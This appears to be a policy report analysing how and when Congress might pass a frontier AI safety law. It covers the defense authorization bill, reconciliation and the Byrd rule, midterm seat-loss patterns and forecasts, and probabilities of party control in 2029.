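The National Defense Authorization Act sets military policy and authorizes a year of defense spending. The House and Senate Armed Services committees each write a version, usually in late spring or early summer. The House committee approved its fiscal 2027 version on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In most recent years, the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees have then negotiated a final text in private, in place of the formal process in which each chamber passes its own bill and a conference committee reconciles the two. They publish the text in December, and members vote within days on thousands of pages they have little or no chance to amend.

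In 2025, leaders put the text of the compromise defense bill into an unrelated Senate bill, according to IANS's *US Congress unveils compromise fiscal 2026 defense bill*. This saves a step because the Senate can take up a House amendment to its own bill without first overcoming a filibuster on the motion to consider it.

Sponsors of an unrelated measure need the consent of the four defense negotiators and of party leaders in both chambers to attach it to the defense bill. By custom they also need the consent of the chairs of the committees that normally handle the subject, and often of the senior minority members. For frontier AI, that would mean Maria Cantwell at Senate Commerce, Frank Pallone at House Energy and Commerce, and probably Ted Cruz. Using the defense bill therefore avoids the Senate's crowded schedule, but sponsors would still need the agreement of the people most likely to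 block an AI bill in committee.

Two of the defense bill's negotiators may be more sympathetic than most to putting duties on AI developers. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs Senate Armed Services until January, cosponsored John Thune's AI bill in 2023. Jack Reed, long the committee's senior Democrat, cowrote the 2024 framework for licensing the riskiest models. Their records don't commit them to including such duties in the defense bill.

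### The defense act for fiscal 2021

The fiscal 2021 defense authorization act included the National AI Initiative Act, which created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and required the government's standards agency to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, but placed no duties on developers. In December 2020, the House passed the defense bill 335–78 and the Senate passed it 84–13. Trump vetoed it on December 23, objecting that it left online platforms' legal protections in place and required the Army to rename bases honoring Confederates. The House overrode the veto 322–87, and the Senate followed 81–13 on January 1, 2021, two days before that Congress ended.

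AI legislation thus became law over a veto without needing two-thirds of Congress to support AI policy itself. But Trump did not object to the AI sections. If he vetoed a defense bill over AI testing requirements, Republicans could ask leaders to remove them and vote again on the rest, and many Democrats would be under pressure to agree.

The Corporate Transparency Act, another part of the same bill, more closely resembles a frontier AI law. Members of Congress had been introducing versions of it since 2008. The act required millions of companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, with fines and prison terms for willful violations. A defense bill can therefore impose binding duties on private companies, even when those duties have little to do with the military.

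### Preemption fails, chip controls advance

In late 2025, Republican leaders tried to use the fiscal 2026 NDAA to override state AI laws. MeriTalk reported that the final text left out the override, despite Trump's support for it, after strong resistance from both parties. Leaders released that text on December 7, several days late, while the chambers argued over key provisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025).

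The final votes help explain why they gave up. The House passed the bill 312–112, with 197 Republicans and 115 Democrats in favor, according to *$900 Billion NDAA* (2025). A majority of those voting was 213, so Republican leaders needed at least 16 Democrats. The Senate passed it 77–20 a week later, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Republicans alone could not have supplied the 60 votes for cloture. A section that most Democrats and some Republicans strongly opposed could have endangered the whole bill. Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws four days after the bill's text came out.

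Chip controls failed that year too. The Senate had passed a defense bill containing Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, lobbied with White House backing to have the act removed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

Banks tried again with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. He got it into the Senate committee's defense bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that it was one of three export-control measures members wanted in the bill. The other two are the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced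 chips shipped abroad, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines.

The defense bill ran into unusual trouble in 2026. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version on July 14 to protest the war in Iran. The motion to advance it got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its version 216–212 a week later, under a rule that would attach a voter ID bill. In mid-October the Senate still had only its committee's text, as Cooper and Burke (2026) show in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

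Opponents of the chip measures kept trying to stop them. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress in November to pass a defense bill that would not harm the AI chip industry. But by then, members of both parties were angry about Nvidia chips reaching China. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of Senate Banking, first signaled support for the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. Also on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China.

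House Republicans published the compromise text on December 8. It would bar the Commerce Department from licensing exports of the most advanced chips to companies based in China, Russia and several other countries. It would also cap shipments of covered chips to China at half the volume sold to users in the United States, according to the Russian news agency РИА Новости's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). Both chambers still have to vote on it. The bill's nine divisions, listed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also cover forest management and water projects, but none is named after the voter ID bill.

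A vote in one chamber seems to matter less than the final negotiation. The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate and was then dropped, while the 2026 chip ban started in a committee bill and reached the compromise text. The politics changed in between. A scandal had weakened Nvidia, and at the December hearing Banks noted with some irritation that Huang now claimed to support the legislation.

A frontier AI section would probably need a similar shift among developers or in the White House. It would also be less closely tied to defense than a ban on selling chips to a military rival. Duties aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks would fit in a defense bill better than a general licensing system would.

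### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Reconciliation is the other way to avoid a separate fight over cloture. The House and Senate first agree on a budget resolution, which instructs certain committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts and does not go to the president. The committees write those changes into a bill. Senate debate on the bill is limited to 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it and a simple majority can pass it.

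The Byrd rule keeps non-budget policy out of budget reconciliation bills. Any senator can challenge a provision that has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy purpose. The presiding officer rules on the challenge, normally following the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan expert on its rules. A provision that fails is removed from the bill unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

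Republicans tested these limits in 2025 with the moratorium on state AI laws. In May the House included a ten-year ban on enforcing most such laws in Trump's tax and spending bill. A plain ban would almost certainly have failed the Byrd rule, so Cruz rewrote it to require states to suspend their AI laws if they wanted a share of federal broadband money. The parliamentarian accepted this condition after Cruz limited it to a new $500 million fund.

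The moratorium therefore survived the budget rules, but the Senate voted to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses, then withdrew her support within a day or so. She offered an amendment to delete the provision, and the Senate adopted it 99–1 in the early hours of July 1. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, its supporters had no reason to go on record defending it.

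Testing duties would probably fail the Byrd rule. The government would spend some money on evaluators and collect some fines, but those sums would be incidental to making AI safer. Even a large budget effect may not be enough. In 2021 the parliamentarian ruled out a $15 minimum wage, although the Congressional Budget Office expected it to add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. A licensing law would have the same problem even if it charged a fee, because its purpose would be to let officials refuse a license.

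Some AI policies could pass this way:

- Congress could give the federal testing office more money.
- It could tax very large training runs, much as it put a charge on methane emissions in a 2022 reconciliation act.
- It could copy Cruz's device and offer subsidies only to developers who accept outside tests. A developer could turn down the money, though, so this would not be a binding law.

The president can veto a reconciliation bill like any other. In January 2016, Barack Obama vetoed a bill that Republicans had passed through reconciliation to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act. Until Trump leaves office, reconciliation would help Democrats about as little as abolishing the filibuster would.

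### The calendar from January 2027

Every pending bill expires on January 3, 2027, when the new Congress meets. The table gives the main openings after that.

| Date | Event | Opening for a frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| January to mid-April 2027 | Democrats' first 100 days | A separate bill with Republican support |
| May to July 2027 | Committees write the fiscal 2028 defense bill | An early place in the text |
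| September 30, 2027 | Annual government funding ends | A spending bill, more likely after a stopgap |
| December 2027 | Final defense bill | A section added in the last negotiation |
| January to early November 2028 | Presidential campaign | A narrow bill, or one meant to draw a veto |
| September 30, 2028 | Funding and the aviation law expire | A section of the next aviation bill, which Senate Commerce writes with House Transportation and Infrastructure |
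| November 2028 to January 3, 2029 | Session after the election | The fiscal 2029 defense bill |

Party leaders want to use the first 100 days for measures that might appeal to Republicans, partly to test how willing they are to make deals, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Court Senate Republicans for Deals* (2026). A modest frontier AI bill would suit that plan, but it would compete with the rest of what Politico called a "long legislative wishlist". Shakeel Hashim's prediction that a strong testing and approval bill would pass within a few months looks too optimistic, because the committees first have to organize, hold hearings and settle the dispute over state laws. Of the six safety laws compared earlier, only Sarbanes-Oxley took less than a year, and a wave of accounting scandals had built support for it.

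December 2027 is a more plausible date. Congress rarely finishes its spending bills by September 30 and often passes a stopgap that lasts into December, when the defense bill is also due. Leaders can then trade sections across several bills, and an AI measure that has already cleared a committee would be ready to include.

The presidential campaign will make bargaining harder in 2028. Members will spend more time away from Washington, and Democrats will be tempted to wait for a Democratic president. If a Democrat wins, they will be most tempted in the session after the election, when they would have only a few weeks to wait.

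To avoid a pocket veto in that last session, a bill would have to reach Trump by about December 21, 2028, so that his ten days to act, not counting Sundays, run out before Congress ends. Even that date leaves almost no time for an override, because Trump could wait until the last permitted day to veto the bill, as he did with the defense bill Congress sent him on December 11, 2020.

### When the duties would begin

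Congress could pass a frontier AI law before January 2029 without any developer having to comply by then. The July version of FRONTIER delays its main duties by a year, and the SAFE AI Act delays most of its duties by 18 months.

| Law enacted | Duties begin after one year | Duties begin after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | April 2028 | October 2028 |
| December 2027 | December 2028 | June 2029 |
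| December 2028 | December 2029 | June 2030 |

Most of SAFE's duties would begin 18 months after it becomes law, so it would have to be enacted by about July 20, 2027, for them to begin under Trump. A defense bill passed that December would be five months too late. A start after his term could make SAFE easier for him to sign, but Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait its biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly.

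A delay also gives opponents time to weaken a law before it has much effect. Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act over Trump's veto in January 2021, but companies did not have to start reporting their owners until January 2024. Lawsuits then interrupted enforcement, and in March 2025 Trump's Treasury Department exempted every company formed in the United States.

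## Why the president's party loses seats at midterms, and how long unified control lasts

The president's party nearly always loses House seats at the midterm, the congressional election halfway through a presidential term. If one party wins the presidency and both chambers in 2028, it will probably lose House seats in November 2030 and may lose its majority there. It could therefore count on controlling the agenda in both chambers for about two years.

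### The record since 1934

From 1934 to 2022, the president's party lost House seats at 20 of 23 midterms. The table summarizes the seat changes listed in Brookings' *Losses by the President's Party in Midterm Elections* (2024).

| President's party, 1934–2022 | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | −27 | −3.4 |
| Median change | −26 | −4 |
| Standard deviation | 24 | 5 |
| Worst result | −72 (1938) | −12 (1946, 1958) |
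| Best result | +9 (1934) | +10 (1934) |
| Midterms without a loss | 3 of 23 | 8 of 23 |

The average seat loss is a poor guide to any one midterm, because the standard deviation is almost as large. Republicans lost 5 House seats under Ronald Reagan in 1986, and Democrats lost 54 under Bill Clinton in 1994.

The three House exceptions came when presidents were unusually popular. In 1934 the economy was recovering under Franklin Roosevelt. In 1998 the economy was booming, and most voters disliked the Republican effort to impeach Bill Clinton. *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026) attributes the Republican gain in 2002 mainly to the surge of support for George W. Bush after the September 11 attacks. The 2002 midterm is the only one since 1954 in which Democrats failed to win the House under a Republican president.

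In 2026 Republicans lost 45 to 47 House seats, depending on the Louisiana runoffs. This is well above average, but seven of the earlier losses were larger. Their loss of nine Senate seats was more unusual, since only the losses of 1946 and 1958 were larger.

### Competing explanations

The oldest theory, surge and decline, traces the loss to the previous presidential election. Angus Campbell proposed in 1960 that an exciting presidential race draws in casual voters, who mostly favor the winner and help that party's candidates for Congress. Two years later, many of them stay home. James Campbell revised the theory, and his *The Presidential Surge and its Midterm Decline in Congressional Elections, 1868-1988* (1991) found that midterm losses were proportional to the party's margin in the previous presidential race, but that voters' judgment of the administration also mattered.

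Franklin Roosevelt in 1936, Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972 each won by more than 20 points, and their parties each lost at least 48 House seats at the next midterm. Donald Trump lost the popular vote in 2016 and won it by less than two points in 2024, so the surge-and-decline theory would predict small losses after both elections, but Republicans lost more than 40 seats each time.

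Edward Tufte treated the midterm as a referendum on the president and the economy. The model in Tufte (1975), *Determinants of the Outcomes of Midterm Congressional Elections*, can be written as

V = β₀ + β₁A + β₂ΔY

V is the national House vote for the president's party, in percentage points above or below its average in the previous eight House elections. A is the president's approval rating, and ΔY is the change in real disposable income per person over the year before the election. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. β₁ is the change in V associated with each extra point of approval, and β₂ is the change associated with each extra dollar of income. In Tufte's estimates, ten more points of approval went with about 1.3 more points of the vote, and $100 more income, a large raise at the prices then used, went with about 3.5 more points.

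Approval and income accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in midterm results from 1938 to 1970. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model fits three coefficients to only nine midterms. Later forecasters have still found the approach useful, and it fits 2026 well. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Trump's approval had fallen to 31 percent in one poll and that voters were angry about prices and the war with Iran.

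The referendum theory explains the size of the losses better than their regularity. Dwight Eisenhower, John F. Kennedy, Reagan and George H. W. Bush each had the approval of more than half the public at a midterm, but their parties still lost seats. In 1988 Robert Erikson compared parties that had won the same share of the House vote in a presidential year, and found that those that had also won the White House did much worse at the midterm. He called this a presidential penalty. A return to normal alone wouldn't explain the difference, because it should affect parties with the same earlier vote share equally.

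Alberto Alesina and Howard Rosenthal offered a reason for such a penalty. In their account, policy is a compromise between the president and Congress:

policy = w × P + (1 − w) × C

where P is the president's position, C is the position of Congress and w is the president's share of influence. Suppose Democrats want 20 on some scale, Republicans want 80, the two branches have equal influence, and a moderate voter wants 50. Under a Republican president, a Democratic Congress gives this voter exactly 50, while a Republican Congress gives 80. The voter should therefore vote Democratic at the midterm. In a presidential year with an uncertain outcome, the same voter doesn't know which way to balance.

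This implies that moderates should turn against the president's party more sharply when they hadn't expected the president to win. Scheve and Tomz tested this prediction in *Electoral Surprise and the Midterm Loss in US Congressional Elections* and found support for it. In 2010 Joseph Bafumi, Erikson and Christopher Wlezien examined polls that asked people which party they would support for the House. Early in midterm years, the polls pointed to a normal result. They then almost always moved toward the party out of the White House. Presidents did not generally become less popular over those months, so a simple referendum on the president can't explain the shift, but balancing can.

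Balancing does not easily explain 1998 and 2002, when voters knew who was president and still gave the president's party more seats. It also requires many moderates to think strategically about the two branches, which some people will doubt. The theories are compatible, though, and Knight's *An Econometric Evaluation of Competing Explanations for The Midterm Gap* (2014) combines a presidential penalty, changing turnout and voters' drift back toward their usual ideology in one model. The safest reading for 2030 is that even a fairly popular president should expect to lose some seats, and that approval and the economy will largely determine how many.

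### Why the Senate is less predictable

Voters choose all 435 House members at every midterm, but only about a third of senators. Those Senate seats were last filled six years earlier, and the party that won more of them then has more to defend. In 2018 Republicans lost 42 House seats but gained a Senate seat, because Democrats had to defend ten seats in states Trump had carried. In 1986 Republicans lost only five House seats but eight Senate seats, many of which they had first won in 1980, when Reagan was elected.

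Forecasters disagree about how much weight to give to which particular seats are up for election. In *Generic Ballot Model Gives Democrats Strong Chance to Take Back House*, Abramowitz used national polls and the number of seats the president's party was defending. His forecast was much more favorable to Senate Democrats than ratings of individual races were. The national approach came closer to the 2026 results.

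### What forecasters expected in 2026

*Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026) introduced a set of academic forecasts made before the election. All 12 House predictions gave Democrats the majority, but most forecasters expected Republicans to narrowly keep the Senate.

Two of the forecasts build on the referendum approach. *Political Economy Forecasts* (Tien and Lewis-Beck 2026) uses approval, income growth and the timing of the president's term, then adjusts for local conditions and candidates. *Updating the Fundamentals* (Quinn, Brush and Smith 2026) revises a similar model after Gallup ended its 88-year approval series. *Forecasting the US Midterm Congressional Elections Without Poll Data* (Whiteley 2026) relies on economic conditions and seat totals since the Civil War.

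*Forecasting a Democratic Resurgence?* (Algara, Hale and colleagues, 2026) combines presidential approval and national House polls with the partisan lean of the seats at stake. *The Transmission Problem* (Carson and Whitford, 2026) gives national conditions more weight as House races become less local. The polling site FiftyPlusOne published its own model, *Election forecast* (2026), in August.

The table converts all the forecasts to Democratic seats, with each forecaster's range in parentheses.

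| Forecast | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Tien and Lewis-Beck | 232 to 248 | 53 or 54 |
| Quinn and colleagues | 257 | 56 |
| Whiteley | 237 | 47 |
| Algara and colleagues | 239 (214–275) | 49 (39–58) |
| Carson and Whitford | 230 (211–250) | – |
| FiftyPlusOne, August | 230 (211–253) | 51 |
| **Result** | **260 to 262** | **56** |

Every House forecast was too low for the Democrats. The five academic ones missed by about 19 seats on average, even if Democrats lose both runoffs. Quinn and colleagues came very close in both chambers, but with a dozen teams making forecasts, one may come that close by luck. Tien and Lewis-Beck started from nearly the same theory and did much less well. Their basic model was also unstable. According to the political scientist Michael Traugott, it implied a Republican loss of 28 seats in October 2025 and 49 in February 2026, after Trump's approval had fallen.

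The polls also underestimated Democrats. One final average had them ahead by 8.9 points. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) put their winning margin at roughly 13 points the next day, and NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) later put it at 14. Pollsters had underestimated Trump's support in three presidential elections, and many had adjusted their samples to match how people had voted in the past. If unusually many Trump voters stayed home, that adjustment would have made the polls too Republican. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it is correct.

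Forecasters predicted which party would control each chamber better than they predicted the margins. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris 2026) lists eight final forecasts and betting markets, which gave Democrats an 84 to 98 percent chance of winning the House and from about even odds to an 82 percent chance of winning the Senate. Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, so he was evaluating his own forecast. Also, one Senate result can't show whether 82 percent was a better estimate than 50.

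For an AI bill, the size of the majority can matter as much as control. With the 51 senators that FiftyPlusOne forecast in August, Democrats would have needed nine Republicans for cloture instead of four.

Forecasting errors in individual races did not cancel out, because the same national shift affected nearly all of them. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *The Democratic Wins No Election Forecaster Expected*, counted more than a dozen such wins. Carson and Whitford had warned that more nationalized elections called for wider ranges, yet the result still fell outside their 80 percent range. The range from Algara and colleagues included the result but stretched from a narrow Republican majority to a Democratic landslide. Estimates of the makeup of Congress in 2029 or 2031 should carry similar uncertainty, especially since nobody yet knows who will be president, how popular that president will be or what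 state the economy will be in.

### How long unified control has lasted

Every new administration since 1993 has begun with unified government.

| Presidency | Unified government | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | January 1993 to January 1995 | Lost both chambers in 1994 |
| George W. Bush | January to June 2001 | One senator left the Republican Party |
| George W. Bush | January 2003 to January 2007 | Lost both chambers in 2006 |
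| Barack Obama | January 2009 to January 2011 | Lost the House in 2010 |
| Donald Trump, first term | January 2017 to January 2019 | Lost the House in 2018 |
| Joe Biden | January 2021 to January 2023 | Lost the House in 2022 |
| Donald Trump, second term | January 2025 to January 2027 | Lost both chambers in 2026 |

Government has been unified for about 14 of the 34 years since January 1993. Unified control ended at a midterm every time except in 2001, when a senator switched parties. George W. Bush was the only president in that period to have unified control after his first midterm, and he regained it at that midterm, an unusual election that followed September 11.

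Unified control used to last longer. Democrats kept it for eight years under Kennedy and Johnson and four under Carter because their House majorities were large enough to absorb midterm losses. Recent majorities have been much smaller. By January, control of the House will have changed five times in 20 years, according to NPR.

Presidents sign a disproportionate share of their best-known laws in their first two years in office. The table lists prominent laws from the five presidencies before Trump's second term. Which laws count as prominent is partly a matter of judgment.

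| Presidency | First two years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | Family leave, 1993 budget, Brady gun law, North American trade agreement, crime law | Telecommunications, welfare reform, health insurance portability, balanced budget, bank deregulation, China trade |
| Bush | 2001 tax cuts, Patriot Act, No Child Left Behind, Sarbanes-Oxley, Homeland Security Department | 2003 tax cuts, Medicare drug benefit, bankruptcy reform, 2005 and 2007 energy laws, bank rescue |
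| Obama | Stimulus, tobacco regulation, Affordable Care Act, Dodd-Frank, open military service for gay people | 2011 deficit deal, 2013 tax deal, school reform, chemical safety, medical research |
| Trump, first term | 2017 tax cuts, criminal justice reform | New North American trade agreement, pandemic relief, public lands funding |
| Biden | Pandemic relief, infrastructure, gun safety, chip subsidies, climate and drug prices | 2023 debt-limit deal, foreign aid with the TikTok measure |

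Half of these 44 laws passed in the first two years of a presidency, although those years made up less than a third of the period. Clinton, Obama, Trump and Biden had unified government in their first two years, but Bush did not for most of his. Four of the five laws from Bush's first two years passed Congress while Democrats controlled the Senate, which fits the earlier evidence that new presidents and crises help major laws pass even under divided government.

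Adding quieter bipartisan laws to the list would probably lower the share passed in a president's first two years. The regulatory laws compared earlier in the report show a similar but weak pattern. Of the five that passed between 1993 and 2024, three came in a president's first two years.

### The midterm of November 2030

Since 1946, the opposing party has gained an average of 28 House seats and two Senate seats at a president's first midterm, according to KSUT (2022), a public radio station. Among presidents from Eisenhower to Biden who first reached office by election, the average loss for the president's party was smaller, at 22 House seats, with a median of 15. The results ranged from a gain of 8 under George W. Bush to a loss of 64 under Obama.

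A party with S House seats can lose up to S − 218 of them and keep its majority. The table applies this rule to all 24 midterms from 1934 to 2026.

| House seats won in 2028 | Loss that ends the majority | Midterms with a loss that large |
|---|---|---|
| 225 | 8 or more | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| 240 | 23 or more | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| 260 | 43 or more | 9 of 24 (38%) |

These frequencies probably exaggerate the difference between small and large majorities. A party with 260 seats holds more districts that usually vote for the other side, so more of its seats are at risk. Even so, a new government with a typical modern majority should expect to lose control of the House in January 2031.

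The Senate seats up for election in 2030 were last filled in 2024, when Democrats won four of them in states Trump carried: Arizona, Michigan, Nevada and Wisconsin. A Democratic president's party would therefore have vulnerable seats to defend, although eight of the nine seats it gained in 2026 won't be up until 2032. If it lost the average three or four seats, it would need three or four more Republican votes each time it sought cloture.

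A nearly finished bill could still pass after a midterm defeat, because the old Congress keeps its powers until January 3. Democrats repealed the ban on openly gay service members in December 2010, after losing the House, and Trump signed criminal justice reform in December 2018, after Republicans lost it. Both bills had support from the other party, which a contested AI bill might lack.

The midterm would affect bargaining long before the election. Leaders would have a reason to move quickly, while members from close districts might avoid a hard vote. The opposition could stall, hoping to win a chamber. The Affordable Care Act took 14 months and Dodd-Frank 18, even with unified government and large majorities, so an AI bill that had to wait behind one or two other priorities could run out of time.

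If the law passed in July 2030 with an 18-month delay like the SAFE AI Act's, its main duties would take effect in January 2032. By then the opposition might control the House. The president could veto a repeal, but the House could refuse to fund the officials responsible for testing the models.

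## Who may govern in 2029 and what they could pass

Democrats have a slightly better than even chance of holding the presidency and both chambers of Congress in January 2029. If they did, they would probably still have fewer than 60 senators, so a president who wanted a strict AI law would need some Republican votes or a change in Senate rules.

### The presidency

In May 2026, bettors on the exchange Kalshi gave Democrats a 62 percent chance of winning the presidency in 2028, according to Octagon AI, a market research service. By October 20, the chance had fallen to 58 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's KPOW Index Puts Democrats at 90% Odds for House Control* (2026). Both figures predate the midterms, but a midterm landslide is weak evidence of who will win the next presidential race. From 1946 to 2022, the president's party lost the House in seven midterms and kept the White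 House two years after four of them.

In all four, the sitting president was running again, which Trump can't do. Eight presidential elections since 1952 have had no sitting president on the ballot, and the president's party won only one of them, in 1988. But in most of those elections, the president's party had held the White House for at least eight years, and Republicans will have held it for only four. Giving the Democrats a 60 percent chance of winning the presidency seems reasonable.

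### Why the three results move together

Most people vote for the same party for president, House and Senate, so a party's chances of winning each can't be multiplied as if they were independent. In 2016, every Senate race went to the party that carried the state for president, and in 2020 Maine was the only exception. In 2024, Democrats won Senate races in four states that Trump carried (Arizona, Michigan, Nevada and Wisconsin). The vice president also breaks ties in the Senate, so a party that wins the presidency needs only 50 senators for control.

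The 2026 Senate markets show how much correlation between races can matter. In August, DeFi Rate's *Individual Prediction Markets Contracts Show Democrats With Path To Senate Control* listed four toss-up races, with the Democrats' chances between 50 and 55 percent in each. They needed three of the four for a majority and went on to win all four. If the races had been independent, their chance of winning at least three would have been about 35 percent, but the market on overall control put their chance of a majority at 46 percent. Some of the gap came from races outside the four, and much of the rest probably came from the likelihood that close races would go to the same party.

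The table gives rough estimates for January 2029.

| President | Congress | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Democrats hold both chambers | 56% |
| Democrat | Republicans hold at least one chamber | 4% |
| Republican | Democrats hold both chambers | 22% |
| Republican | Each party holds one chamber | 13% |
| Republican | Republicans hold both chambers | 5% |

These figures imply that Democrats have about a 79 percent chance of winning the House and a 94 percent chance of controlling the Senate. Multiplying the two together, and then by 60 percent, would give unified Democratic government only a 45 percent chance. The same method would give unified Republican government about a 0.5 percent chance, a tenth of the estimate in the table.

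Before the midterms, bettors saw a Republican sweep as much more likely than they do now. In mid-June, Kalshi bettors put the chance of a Democratic sweep of the presidency, Senate and House at 45 percent and a Republican one at 30 percent, according to Prediction Hunt, which tracks such markets. Republicans have since lost nine Senate seats and more than 40 House seats, and to sweep they would need to win most of those seats back in one election.

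To take the House, Republicans need to gain 43 to 45 seats, depending on the Louisiana runoffs. No party has gained that many in a presidential year since 1948. That was also the only time since the Second World War that a party lost the House two years after winning it at a midterm. But many of the Democrats' new seats are in districts that usually vote Republican, and states could redraw their maps before 2028. If a Republican wins the presidency, the House is close to a toss-up.

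### The Senate seats of 2028

Democrats will defend 16 of the 34 Senate seats up for election in 2028, and Republicans will defend 18. 270toWin's *Inside Elections 2026 Senate Ratings* counted 15 Democratic and 17 Republican seats, leaving out Ohio and Florida because both were holding special elections in 2026. Democrats won Ohio and Republicans kept Florida. The table lists the seats most likely to change hands, with the winner's margin in each state's 2024 presidential vote.

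| Democrats defend | 2024 margin | Republicans defend | 2024 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Trump by 11 | Wisconsin | Trump by 1 |
| Arizona | Trump by 6 | North Carolina | Trump by 3 |
| Nevada | Trump by 3 | Alaska | Trump by 13 |
| Georgia | Trump by 2 | Florida | Trump by 13 |
| Pennsylvania | Trump by 2 | Iowa | Trump by 13 |
| New Hampshire | Harris by 3 | Kansas | Trump by 16 |

Republicans start with 44 senators. Even with a Republican vice president to break ties, they would have to win all six seats in the left-hand column and lose none of their own. This is why the estimate for unified Republican government is so low.

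Chuck Schumer has said he hopes to get close to 60 seats in 2028. To reach 60, Democrats would have to hold all 16 seats they are defending and win four more. Wisconsin and North Carolina are obvious targets, but the other two would have to come from states that Trump won by 13 points or more. That is less far-fetched than it was a year ago, because Democrats won Senate races in Alaska, Iowa and Kansas in 2026, but that was the worst midterm for Republicans in decades. Democrats have perhaps an 8 percent chance of winning the presidency, the House and at least 60 Senate seats.

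Some Democratic gains would help an AI bill less than the seat count suggests. Half of the dozen Republican senators considered earlier as possible votes for AI rules hold seats up for election in 2028, including Jerry Moran in Kansas, Lisa Murkowski in Alaska and Ashley Moody in Florida. Moran has already backed licensing for the riskiest models, so the bill might gain little if a Democrat replaced him. If Jon Ossoff of Georgia won the presidency, the state's governor would choose a temporary replacement in the Senate, and Democrats could lose a vote for cloture.

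### What would stand in the way

| Government in 2029 | Probability | Main obstacle to a binding AI law | Strongest law that seems plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic, fewer than 60 senators | 48% | The last few Republicans needed for cloture | Testing, with an emergency power to stop a model |
| Democratic, 60 or more senators | 8% | The least willing Democratic senator | Approval for the most dangerous models |
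| Democratic president, Republican chamber | 4% | Republican leaders who control the floor | Reporting or testing, with preemption |
| Republican president, at least one Democratic chamber | 35% | The president, then the dispute over state laws | Reporting or testing, with preemption |
| Republican in all three | 5% | Republican leaders, then a Democratic filibuster | Reporting, with preemption |

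If Democrats lost two Senate seats in 2028 but won the presidency, they would need six Republicans for cloture instead of four. That would still be easier than finding the eleven they need to override a Trump veto. Republican senators would no longer have to defy a president of their own party, although they might be less willing to give a Democratic president a victory.

With exactly 60 seats, Democrats would not need any Republican votes, but any one Democratic senator could block the bill. In 2009 Joe Lieberman of Connecticut, an independent who sat with the Democrats, used that power to remove a government-run insurance plan from the health care bill. In 2029 the senator with that power might represent Ohio or Kansas and think that requiring approval for new models goes too far.

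A Republican president facing a Democratic House or Senate would leave AI legislation roughly where it will be in 2027, except that Trump's successor would be starting a term and could set a new AI policy without having to disown an earlier one. Republicans in full control would probably want to override state laws, but with 50 or 51 senators they would need nine or ten Democratic votes. Those Democrats could demand federal duties in return, so even unified Republican government might produce a modest law.

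### The filibuster when a president would sign

Changing the sixty-vote rule is much more attractive when the president would sign the bills that follow. With a Democratic vice president to break a tie, Democrats would also need only 50 votes for the change instead of 51. If they still had 56 senators, they could make the change even if six of them voted against it.

The four caucus members who publicly oppose abolishing the filibuster have been more open to exceptions. Mark Warner, Jacky Rosen and Angus King all voted in January 2022 to weaken it for a voting rights bill that Joe Biden would have signed. John Fetterman campaigned that year on abolishing it. Fetterman's seat is up in 2028, while the terms of the other three run until at least 2031.

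Democratic leaders have also been more willing to weaken the filibuster when they hoped to govern. At the party's 2024 convention, Schumer said Democrats would try to get around it to pass voting rights bills if they won, and would discuss doing the same for abortion rights. Kamala Harris endorsed a filibuster exception for abortion a month later. Neither proposed one for AI, and a frontier AI bill would still need 60 votes under an exception written for voting rights.

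An AI bill would benefit mainly if Democrats abolished the Senate's 60-vote rule or brought back the talking filibuster. There is perhaps a one in four chance that a Democratic government with fewer than 60 senators would do either in its first two years. The chance would rise if Republicans blocked several popular bills early in the term.

If the rule changed, passage would depend on the House and on the 50th most supportive senator, probably a moderate Democrat. A testing law could then pass without any Republican votes. An approval law might too, but it would have to satisfy Democrats who have promised voters cheaper electricity and more jobs as well as safer AI.

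### Where the likely candidates stand

JD Vance has the clearest record on AI regulation of the leading Republicans. At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he warned European governments against burdensome rules. When AI executives asked for government oversight in September 2026, he said the request felt like a "Trojan horse". *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says he fears that regulation would help China but also suspects the largest AI companies of using it to shut out smaller competitors.

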